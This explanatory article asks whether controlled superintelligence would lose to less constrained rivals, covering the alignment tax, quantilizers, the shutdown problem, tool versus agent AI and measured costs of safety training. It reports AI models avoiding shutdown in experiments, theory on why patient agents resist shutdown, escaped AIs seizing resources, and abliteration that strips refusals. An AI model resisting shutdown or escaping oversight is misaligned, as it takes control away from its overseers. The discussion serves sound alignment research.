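# Whether controlled superintelligence would lose to less constrained rivals

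## What is the claim that controlled AI loses to less constrained rivals?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far more capable than people in almost every field. A controlled superintelligence is one that people can still direct, correct and shut down. Since at least 1993, some writers on AI have argued that such control would be a competitive disadvantage because it would reduce speed or capability or add expense. In their view, developers who did without it would pull ahead, and control would survive only where somebody kept uncontrolled competitors out.

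Control has several parts. Oversight means that a person or another AI system checks what an AI does or plans, with the power to stop it. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown from the people responsible for it. Alignment concerns what the AI is trying to do. In *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, uses "intent alignment" to mean that an AI is actually trying to do what people want, whether or not it is good at doing it. Control and alignment can each exist without the other. People might hold a badly aligned AI in check for a while by confining it to an isolated computer, and an AI with excellent values might still refuse to let anyone switch it off.

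Suppose a pharmacist spends two minutes checking each new prescription against the patient's other medicines, which is a small-scale form of oversight. A rival pharmacy that hands over the pills at once will serve more customers in an hour, and if customers care mostly about waiting time, it will take business from the careful one. But the rival will eventually give somebody a dangerous combination, and some of its customers will go back to the careful pharmacy. The competition therefore depends on the net loss from checking, which is what the careful pharmacy loses by being slower minus what it gains by making fewer mistakes. For AI, the corresponding net loss is the handicap of control. A less constrained rival is any competitor that gives up less for control, whether an AI acting on its own or people running AI with fewer checks.

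### From Vinge's aside to the alignment tax

In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine, one that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought Good had not followed this through. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) considered two ways of keeping such a machine safe. He argued that physical confinement would fail because a mind thinking a million times faster than its keepers would eventually give them "helpful advice" that set it free. The alternative was to build rules into the machine, but he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that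 human competition would then favour the more dangerous models.

Vinge made nearly the whole argument in that one sentence, which he offered as an opinion without explaining why safe rules must weaken a machine. He thought competition would also make bans fail, because a country or company that forbade an advance in automation would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Two decades later the argument was a standard one. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. They reasoned that an AGI free to act could serve its creators better than a confined one, so developers were unlikely to all confine theirs. They doubted that even an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, would stay an oracle for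 long. Trading algorithms already made decisions within fractions of a second, too fast for a person to vet. The US military wanted to move the operators of its robot weapons from "in the loop", where a person gives the order to fire, to "on the loop", where a person watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. Both examples come from fields in which an opponent can exploit a moment's delay, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over in such fields. Their argument is much weaker for work that doesn't require split-second decisions.

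None of these writers said how big the disadvantage would be, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, proposed a figure in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). He reasoned that alignment takes extra code and extra testing, and rules out doing everything the fastest way. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one taking every possible shortcut and the other hurrying where it could while keeping its chance of success above 25%. He proposed that the careful project would need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever was less. He supported this largely with analogies, such as the extra checking that goes into a space probe that nobody can repair after launch. Such analogies make some delay very plausible, but they are a poor guide to whether it is 50% or 5%, and that difference matters a good deal.

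The phrase "alignment tax" seems to have come later. According to Wiktionary's entry, the first recorded use was in Christiano's talk in San Francisco on 29 August 2019, and he credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano introduced it with "I like this notion", so people may well have been using the phrase in conversation before anyone wrote it down. He meant what he would lose by insisting on alignment if he had to choose between an AI that robustly tried to do what he wanted and a more competent one.

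Later definitions are a little wider. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. It describes a scale from "No Tax" to "Max Tax". Under "No Tax", aligning the system loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. Under "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all of its performance, so the only choices are an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The real tax presumably lies in between. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* gives "safety tax" as another name. Both entries credit Christiano with distinguishing two possible responses, which are finding ways to get developers to pay the tax and doing research that lowers it.

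Christiano's diagram *AI alignment landscape* shows the alignment tax as part of alignment only, and treats making AI competent as a separate problem without a tax. For a contest between rivals, it is better to use the term broadly, for any disadvantage that comes from making an AI aligned or safe, compared with an equivalent AI built without that effort. It makes little difference to a waiting customer whether the delay came from training the model or from a person approving its work.

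### The argument in five premises

A large tax need not mean a large handicap, and a handicap need not mean defeat. To get from Vinge's aside to his pessimism takes five premises:

1. Keeping a very capable AI under control costs something.
2. That cost persists, or grows, as AI becomes more capable.
3. Some rivals do not pay it.
4. The difference is large enough to decide the contest.
5. Nothing offsets the difference, neither the benefits of control itself nor any other advantage of those who use it.

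It follows that controlled superintelligence lasts only where somebody prevents such rivals from arising or from competing.

Few people would dispute that control costs something. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, a talk to researchers, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) said that safety is expensive and that keeping a human in the loop will become very hard and very expensive. He offered this as a forecast, without figures. He also gave a reason to expect that some developers will not pay for safety. Safety from human extinction is a common good that everyone enjoys, whoever pays for it, so no single developer has enough incentive to invest in it.

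It is far less clear whether this disadvantage would last. *Scalable AI control*, Christiano's essay on the explanatory website Arbital, describes his aim as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can contribute to human values and how well they can pursue other values. No such gap seemed to exist when he wrote, but he feared that one might open if the best AI systems turned out to be good at pursuing simple or easily measured objectives and human values could not be put in those terms. The disadvantage might also disappear. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, pointed out in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that an alignment method that kept working at every level of capability would only need to be developed once. After it had been found and shared, careless developers would save little by ignoring it. Leike did not think the field had such a method, and he expected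 existing techniques to stop working once models took on tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

Even if safety measures are a lasting disadvantage that some rivals avoid, the careful developer may still win. A developer with a twelve-month lead can take a six-month delay and stay ahead. An AI that could copy whatever its rivals did to gain influence, which alignment researchers call strategy stealing, might keep its share of power even if its goals differed from theirs. There may also be no disadvantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* disputes the old prediction that safe AI must cost significantly more than an equally capable unaligned system. If alignment makes a system more useful on balance, the careful developer has no net disadvantage and the argument fails.

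The conclusion follows only if all five premises hold, which is a demanding condition. If control imposes a disadvantage that is lasting, decisive and uncompensated, people can make the argument fail only by ensuring that no rival escapes that disadvantage, which is why the remedy takes the form of prevention. Companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford large alignment taxes, Leike wrote, unless somebody enforces alignment standards on all of them. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, another of Christiano's essays, lists some ways of living with safe but inefficient AI. Researchers might agree among themselves to develop and distribute safe AI first. Governments might restrict the deployment of unsafe AI or seize the resources it controlled. Or a single cautious project might have a large enough lead to stay ahead despite the inefficiency, either indefinitely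 or until AI that was both safe and efficient arrived. Christiano was sceptical of most of these approaches, particularly the draconian ones that a very large inefficiency would require. The extreme case is a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level that can prevent any serious rival.

"Losing" is also ambiguous. A hostile rival might destroy a controlled AI or the people who run it. A careful developer might instead sell a little less each year until its AI no longer mattered, or it might drop its checks to keep up, and so survive as a company but no longer have a controlled AI. A handicap too small to cause the first outcome could still cause the other two.

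### Four kinds of rival

The premise that some rivals avoid the burdens of control covers very different competitors, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

The most alarming rival is a misaligned AI that has escaped its developers and acts for itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay an argument that continued existence and more resources are useful for almost any goal. An AI that reasoned this way would tend to copy itself, break into other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, and it would not wait for approval. However, it would be at a disadvantage in other ways, because it would hold no legal property and would have to hide from people who wanted to shut it down.

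An AI that obeys an unscrupulous owner is a different case. A dictator who wants help with weapons or a political takeover has as much reason as anyone to fear an AI that ignores orders, and so needs much of the same alignment and oversight. The dictator's advantage is being free of legal and moral limits. The difficulty of building obedience therefore gives this rival no edge, unless the owner is desperate enough to risk using an AI that might not obey. Sotala and Yampolskiy take that possibility from the economist James Miller, who argues that a person who was dying, or losing a war, might rationally set a dangerous AI free, since even a small chance of rescue is better than near-certain death.

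The most familiar rival is a similar commercial developer with fewer checks. Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious safety measures, which also interfered with some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer restrictions and spread more widely. Leike warned that this was only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. The example also involves image filters, which are quite different from controls on a superintelligence.

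Finally, an AI may have an edge simply because its values contain fewer prohibitions. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), a writer on the future of AI, started from an older worry that extremely efficient self-copying AIs in a hypercompetitive economy would crowd out art, leisure and everything else that is unprofitable. He asked why the same reasoning would not defeat any plan for aligned AI to compete with unaligned AI, since at least one unaligned system will take unethical shortcuts that the aligned ones will not. Relaxing human oversight would not remove this disadvantage, because the prohibitions are part of what makes the aligned AI aligned. But Kokotajlo thought the gains from such shortcuts could well be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense competition.

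### Which costs lose which contests

Whether a disadvantage decides a contest depends on what kind it is. Leike distinguished three kinds, which he called taxes. A performance tax is a loss of capability on a task compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing, and payment for people who rate the model's answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

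Scores are hard to compare with money, so Leike suggested measuring a performance tax by the extra computing an aligned model must use, when it runs, to raise its score from Z′ back to Z. If the model has to produce two answers to every question and keep the better one, it uses twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs the best of four answers, but only on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%. Counted the same way as the first case, the tax is 30%, because the model would have had to produce one of the four answers anyway.

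Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because customers can easily switch suppliers. He allowed that a tenfold or even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable for an AI that does alignment research inside a laboratory, which has no customers to lose. If such research would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could probably afford. This calculation assumes that the tax does not compound from one generation of AI to the next. Delay would still be a problem, because alignment research that falls behind the growth of capability is of little use unless everyone agrees to slow down.

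Kokotajlo had earlier divided competitiveness in a similar way. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its competitors or better, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready about as soon. Each tax most directly lowers one kind of competitiveness, and Kokotajlo described a future in which each kind would matter a great deal.

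| Tax (Leike) | What it chiefly lowers (Kokotajlo) | A future in which that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Performance-competitiveness | Factions scheme against each other for almost a decade, and the best AI advisers win |
| Development | Cost-competitiveness | Billions of AI agents gradually take over the world economy, with nobody in charge |
| Time to deployment | Date-competitiveness | One system improves so suddenly that whoever has it first gains a decisive advantage |

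Kokotajlo offered these futures as illustrations, not as the most likely outcomes. They show how much the assessment of a safety measure can depend on the scenario. In the sudden case, a project that finishes 100 days behind its competitor loses, even if its AI costs half as much and is twice as capable. In the gradual economic case, the 100 days hardly matter and the same project would do very well, because performance and price together determine which designs spread.

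The correspondence is loose in one important way, because extra computing can recover lost performance but no amount of it can restore an action that the AI's rules forbid. If a model has become somewhat worse at answering questions, its developer can spend more on computing to make up the difference. The performance tax then becomes a running cost, which a rich faction in the decade-long struggle could pay without giving up anything that mattered to the outcome.

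A long competition lets many designs appear and gives small differences in cost and performance time to outweigh luck, which puts any AI that refuses to cut corners at a disadvantage. But a very short race may leave no time to align any AI. Kokotajlo suggested that the best hope lay in between, in a contest where being early is a moderate advantage.

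## Why might control make an AI less effective?

The simplest reason to expect a cost is that control removes options. An AI that must ask before it spends money, or must never deceive anyone, has fewer plans to choose from than an AI without those rules. If F is the set of all plans, R is the set that the rules permit, and U(a) measures how well plan a turns out, then

max U(a) over R ≤ max U(a) over F.

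The best permitted plan can equal the best plan overall but never beat it. On this argument, a restriction cannot help an AI, but it may not hurt either, since the best plan may be a permitted one. Vinge's prediction that safe machines would be clearly inferior also assumes that the rules exclude the plans that would have won.

The argument also assumes that the AI finds the plan that is best by the right standard. Suppose a hospital asks an AI to shorten its waiting list, and the AI comes up with three plans.

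| Plan | Cut in the waiting list | Real benefit to patients (in arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| Open evening clinics | 20% | 20 |
| Move appointments around without a clerk's approval | 30% | 25 |
| Strike off anyone who misses one phone call | 60% | −40 |

Now the hospital adds a rule that a clerk must approve any change to a patient's place on the list, which in practice rules out the second and third plans. If the AI ranks plans by their real benefit, the rule leaves patients 5 units worse off, because the AI has to choose evening clinics. If it ranks them by the length of the list, the rule leaves patients 60 units better off, because the AI can no longer choose the third plan.

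A restriction can also help an AI that has the right objective but too little time. A chess program that gives every legal move equal attention cannot look far ahead, so it may play better if it ignores the obviously bad ones. This benefit should shrink as the AI gets better at searching, but a wrong objective becomes more dangerous because the AI is more likely to find a plan like the third one.

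Preventing harm offsets a restriction's competitive disadvantage only to the extent that the developer would have suffered the harm itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market and is indifferent to causing a crash. A rule against reckless trades would clearly benefit the public, but it might not benefit the AI's owner, who could have made a fortune by betting on falling prices.

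### Adjustable trade-offs

Most safety measures can be applied to different degrees. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes compares them to a dial that runs from "more safe but less capable" to less safe but more capable. He thinks such dials are bad but inevitable, and that it therefore makes no sense to reject a safety proposal merely because it has one.

Some testing before release improves the product, so even a developer who cared nothing for safety would do it. Testing beyond that point takes people and computers away from the next model. Limiting an AI's access to money, the unfiltered internet and spare computers reduces what it can accomplish, but also reduces the damage it could do before anyone stops it if it is misaligned. Strict obedience to law and custom prevents some excellent actions as well as some harmful ones, and waiting for human approval takes time.

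Byrnes expects some ambitious or desperate people to sacrifice safety for capability. Insurance would not restrain them much, since an accident could leave nobody alive to sue the insurer. He thinks the worst tradeoff is one where making an AI safe reduces its capability in a way that no extra time, money or computing can make up for. He would reject a proposal with this tradeoff if the safe AI were also too weak to help with alignment research. Otherwise, the proposal might still be a step toward something better.

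If outsiders can check how strictly a developer has set a control, a government can enforce a minimum. A control that inspectors can verify may therefore end up in wider use than one that developers can quietly switch off, even if the verifiable control makes the AI less effective.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer who will sacrifice only so much usefulness and chooses the precautions that add the most safety within that limit. But Redwood warns that developers do not necessarily choose this way. A developer who has overlooked a precaution that barely reduces usefulness, while adopting one that reduces it a lot, could become both safer and more useful by switching. Its current loss of usefulness would therefore overstate the loss that control requires.

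### A dial with exact numbers

Taylor's quantilizer is an AI design with one adjustable number, q. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. It ranks these actions by how well they score on the stated objective, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to how likely each action was originally. It imitates ordinary behaviour when q is 1, and as q approaches zero it behaves increasingly like a maximiser, an AI that always takes the highest-scoring action.

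The safety guarantee takes two lines. Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and h(a) the harm it does that the objective fails to count, which is never less than zero. Discarding all but the top fraction q multiplies the probability of any remaining action by 1/q at most. So

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour.

With q = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times the ordinary amount. For example, suppose there are 10,000 equally likely plans, one of which would do $1 million of damage. Assume the worst case, in which the damaging plan also scores highest.

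| q | Plans kept | Average rank of the chosen plan (1 is best) | Chance of the damaging plan | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 0.01% | $100 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50.5 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 5.5 | 10% | $100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 | 100% | $1,000,000 |

Most of the improvement in rank comes early. Lowering q from 1 to 0.01 gains 4,950 places, while the last step gains four and a half places and makes the expected harm ten times larger. A quantilizer gives up very little if the fifth-best plan is nearly as good as the best, but a great deal if only the best plan wins the contract.

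*When to use quantilization* restates Taylor's proof that quantilizing achieves the highest expected score of any selection method that guarantees that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as usual. *Explained simply quantilizers* treats q as a setting that people could adjust to their tolerance for risk, although it describes the design as purely theoretical so far.

The guarantee depends on hidden effects being harmful or neutral. If some ordinary actions had huge hidden benefits, these could cancel out huge hidden harms in the average, and the top 1% of actions might be mostly the harmful ones. Only plain imitation would then be sure to do no worse than ordinary behaviour. Even without that problem, capping harm at 100 times the ordinary level is a poor guarantee if ordinary behaviour already carries some risk of catastrophe.

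For superintelligence, the more serious limitation is the starting distribution. If people would think of a brilliant plan only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer that imitates them has little chance of choosing it unless q is around one in a billion, and at that value the guarantee allows a billion times the ordinary harm. To stay safe, a quantilizer can be only somewhat better than the people it imitates. A rival that maximises doesn't have this limit.

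### Patience and shutdown

Some of the qualities that make an AI useful may also make it harder to turn off. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves a version of this conflict for patience, an agent's readiness to accept less now in return for more later. The alignment writer Wei Dai has also suspected that corrigibility, an AI's willingness to be corrected or shut down, is a competitive disadvantage.

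His example is an agent whose job is to discover facts. ⟨50, shutdown⟩ means that it discovers 50 facts at the first step and people shut it down at the second. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩. It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩, because the additional step yields nothing. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. It would give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second, and a more patient agent would give up more.

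The general theorem does not assume any instinct for survival. Besides patience, it makes four assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
- It is indifferent between two runs if they achieve the same amount at every step and shutdown comes at the same time.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
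- Its preferences are complete, so for any two options it either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal.

Under these conditions the agent will sometimes be willing to sacrifice earlier achievements either to prevent its shutdown or to bring it about. But interfering with the button might require a larger sacrifice than the agent would accept. Developers could also make the agent less patient, but that would make it less useful. Or they could train it to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still talk its operator out of pressing it.

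Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that an AI that prefers to keep running would not necessarily resist an order to stop. His dog would rather eat something revolting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to continue its work until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that something has gone wrong, which would give an AI that cared at all about human welfare a new reason to stop. This is a good reply for an AI that knows less than its operators, but a weaker one where the AI has information they lack, because it may calculate that the request is a mistake. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models such situations and concludes that designers may have to choose between an AI that defers and one that achieves the highest payoff.

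Experiments on existing models give Thorstad some support. He recounts a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from confusion about which instruction took priority, and clearer wording takes almost no effort.

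Unfinished work still seems to affect whether agents accept shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for testing whether AI agents obey, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded task and lets the agent verify who sent it. One reason agents gave for carrying on was that the task took priority. This is roughly what Thornley's theory predicts, though a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour.

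Thornley's own solution is to drop the assumption that preferences are complete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have "preferences only between same-length trajectories", or POST. Such an agent ranks any two runs of the same length, but has no preference between a short run and a long one, however good either may be. To train it, developers lower its reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, while hiding its earlier choices from it, so that it learns to choose among lengths at random.

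This does not mean the agent would choose at random whether to obey. Outside such simple training tasks, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley argues that a competent agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. Suppose a badly aligned agent cares only about making paperclips and can either allow shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it makes one fewer paperclip now but raises the chance of a second working step from 10% to 90%.

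| | Paperclips if it works for one step | Paperclips if it works for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares 1.2 with 1.8 and resists shutdown. The POST agent compares the options one length at a time and allows shutdown because that is better at both lengths. This reasoning works whenever resistance uses resources that the agent could have spent on its goal, and Thornley thinks it nearly always does.

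An agent that ignores how likely it is to be shut down can still invest, but it will pass up some good investments. Suppose it can add $1 to its user's bank account now or $3 at the next step, with a 1% chance that somebody shuts it down in between. It adds the payoff if it is shut down to the payoff if it isn't, ignoring how likely each is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so it invests. But if the later payment were only $1.50, investing would score 1.5 and the agent would take the dollar, even though investing has an expected value of nearly $1.49. Developers could reduce such losses by training the agent to give more weight to the outcomes where it runs longer, but the weights would be fixed in advance and would sometimes be wrong.

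Thorstad thinks POST makes agents much less effective. In *Towards shutdownable agents*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in games on small grids, where they could collect coins and press a button to make the game longer. The agents came close to the best possible scores for both usefulness and neutrality about length. But the usefulness score compared each agent with the best result for a game of the length it had chosen, so choosing a short game with few coins didn't lower an agent's score. Thorstad points out that an ordinary agent would have lengthened the game and collected more. A POST agent can lose up to half of the available coins when there are two equally likely lengths, and up to nine-tenths when there are ten.

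These grids exaggerate the problem, because the agent's choice in them fully determines how long it runs, so it picks at random. It wouldn't pick at random if the lengths were uncertain, but it still wouldn't use any resources just to keep itself running, even when its owner would want it to. That is a small loss for a company that looks after its own servers, but potentially a large one for an AI that has to survive attacks without help.

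### Advice and action

Another way to control an AI is to let it advise but not act. In 2011 the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky called such a system a "tool", with Google Maps as his example. A tool works out the best action and displays it for a person to consider, whereas an agent takes the action itself.

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly for economic reasons. People want a task done rather than advice on how to do it, and a person who has to carry out each suggestion adds delay and mistakes. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. By about 2007 the programs were so good that teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more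 recent article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that AI companies are trying to build agents because their users want them.

Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think will learn more than one that passively receives examples. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by predicting the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that had never come up in human games.

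Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof. An agent can always choose to only give advice, so it can do everything a tool can do and more. This is the restricted-set argument with advice as the restricted set, and it has the same weakness, which is that an agent with a flawed objective may act when it should only have advised. Gwern cautions that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help.

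Gwern's argument about intelligence is strong, but it supports less than the essay's title suggests. Most of the examples concern choices inside a computation or during training, such as which part of an image to examine or which example to learn from next. AlphaGo had to make millions of moves on a simulated board, but it needed no power over anything else. A developer could use all these techniques to train a system and then permit it only to give advice. That system would still be at a disadvantage in fields where learning requires real-world experiments or where advice goes out of date within seconds. There is also a risk that it will advise its users to let it act. *Tools want to become agents* points out that if someone asks a tool for the best way to use their resources, the tool is one of those resources, and the best plan may be to give it that freedom.

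Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed an alternative to both the passive adviser and the all-purpose agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources. One service might design a bridge, another might look for faults in the design, and others might develop new services as people needed them. Together, the services could do anything a general agent could, without any single system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

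Drexler argues that bounded AI services can compete with general agents because customers pay for tasks. If a specialised service designs bridges as well as a general agent would, the customer gains nothing from the agent's wider goals. His scheme also does not need a person to approve every step, since services can act and can automate most of the work of improving AI. Commercial demand for agents is weaker evidence against him than it appears, because an AI that books a flight and then stops is still a bounded service. His argument is most convincing for work that divides into parts with checkable results. In a war or a hostile takeover, where plans must constantly change in response to an opponent, handing work from one service to another could be a disadvantage. Customers might also link services together until the combination behaved like the open-ended agent the services were supposed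 to replace.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a stricter separation in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what people had observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities instead of a single confident answer. They argued that safety and capability would improve together, because more computing power would make the system's answers more accurate and therefore safer.

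They expected it to compete where the product is knowledge, by helping researchers form hypotheses and plan experiments, but not to drive agents out of the market. Where people insisted on using agents, it would serve as a guardrail, estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if it was too high. This is a sensible answer to the objection that advice alone is not enough, but it brings back part of the competitive disadvantage. The agent has to wait for each estimate, and false alarms block some good actions. A rival without the guardrail avoids both problems. Whether the guarded agent is still the better product depends on how fast and accurate the estimates are, and on how much the agent's mistakes would otherwise have lost its owner.

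## How much capability do safety training and safeguards cost today's models?

Researchers can directly measure part of the capability lost to control. They test a model, train it to be safer, and then give it the same tests again. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the performance tax as the score before safety training minus the score after. If a model solves 80 of 100 maths problems before the training and 74 afterwards, the tax on that test is 6 percentage points. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on models that reason at length before answering, adds that there is no tax if the score stays level or rises.

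Researchers can measure how much capability a model loses in safety training by subtracting its test score after the training from its score before. The result depends heavily on which tests they choose, how they do the training and which model they start from.

### Finding a fair baseline

The ideal baseline would be a model trained to be helpful but given no safety training. Developers build such models but keep them private. The raw model produced by pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, is a poor substitute because it can barely follow instructions. Many studies therefore add safety training to a released chat model that its developer has already trained for safety. They measure how the added training affects capability but miss any capability lost during the developer's own safety training.

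In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared each of four released models with a public copy whose ability to refuse had been removed. The models had between 27 and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Abliteration, the technique used to make such copies, finds the direction in a model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then changes the parameters so that they no longer produce any activity in that direction.

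On ordinary tests in ten languages, the safe originals did better than the copies.

| Model | Original | Copy without refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.9 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 69.2 | 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 62.2 |

The abliterated copy of Gemma scored nearly 4 points lower than the original. It is much more likely that abliteration damaged the copy than that safety training improved the model. Anyone who used these copies as a benchmark baseline would underestimate how much capability safety training removes, and might conclude that it adds some.

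The main experiment used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether the original model or its copy gave the more helpful answer. Yoon and colleagues call the copy's win rate the "safety cost", and 50% means a tie. In English, the copy of Llama won 50% of the time, the copy of Qwen2.5 28% and the copy of Gemma 17.5%. So the judge mostly rated the original Gemma's answers more helpful, even on requests chosen to provoke needless refusals.

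Because of the damage, the differences between languages are more informative than the win rates themselves. Averaged over Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, the copy's win rate was 19.3 points higher than in English for Gemma, 10.9 points higher for Qwen2.5, almost the same for Llama and 10.3 points lower for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to safety training that often doesn't take effect outside English. Longer answers explain some of the gap for Gemma and Qwen2.5, which shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points when the two answers were of similar length. On everyday requests with nothing alarming in them, the gap fell to 6.2 points for Gemma and vanished for Qwen2.5. Much of the loss in helpfulness occurred without refusals, because the original models often answered with less practical detail.

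A cleaner baseline came from training two versions of a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, from its raw state. Both learned from the same 60,000 examples of following instructions, then one received another 20,000 ordinary examples and the other received 20,000 English safety examples. On harmless but alarming requests in English, the version without safety data won 57.9% of the time, a real but modest advantage on atypical requests. In the other languages, the safety-trained version won more often.

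### InstructGPT and the partial cure

OpenAI met the problem in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions by using people's ratings of its answers. The raters much preferred the new model, but it had become worse at several standard tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the scores for the largest version, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

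| Test | GPT-3 | After training on ratings | With the cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

OpenAI reversed the drop in scores by continuing to train the model on the kind of text it had originally learned from, with eight such samples for every training episode based on ratings. It also tried penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its earlier behaviour, but on the smallest version, even a penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores.

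The fix helped less when the prompt had no worked examples. The DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the fix raised it only to 15.2. It is also unclear how much of the original loss came from training for safety, because the ratings rewarded helpfulness and following instructions as well as avoiding harm.

### Reasoning models

Some of the largest losses occur in models trained to reason step by step. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the experiment, every refusal followed the same short line of thought, while in the other each followed a long chain of reasoning about the question. They then tested the model on competition maths, a broader set of maths problems and graduate-level science.

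| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the short refusals made the model very safe, but worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. Training on the reasoned refusals lowered its reasoning score by 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of harmful questions.

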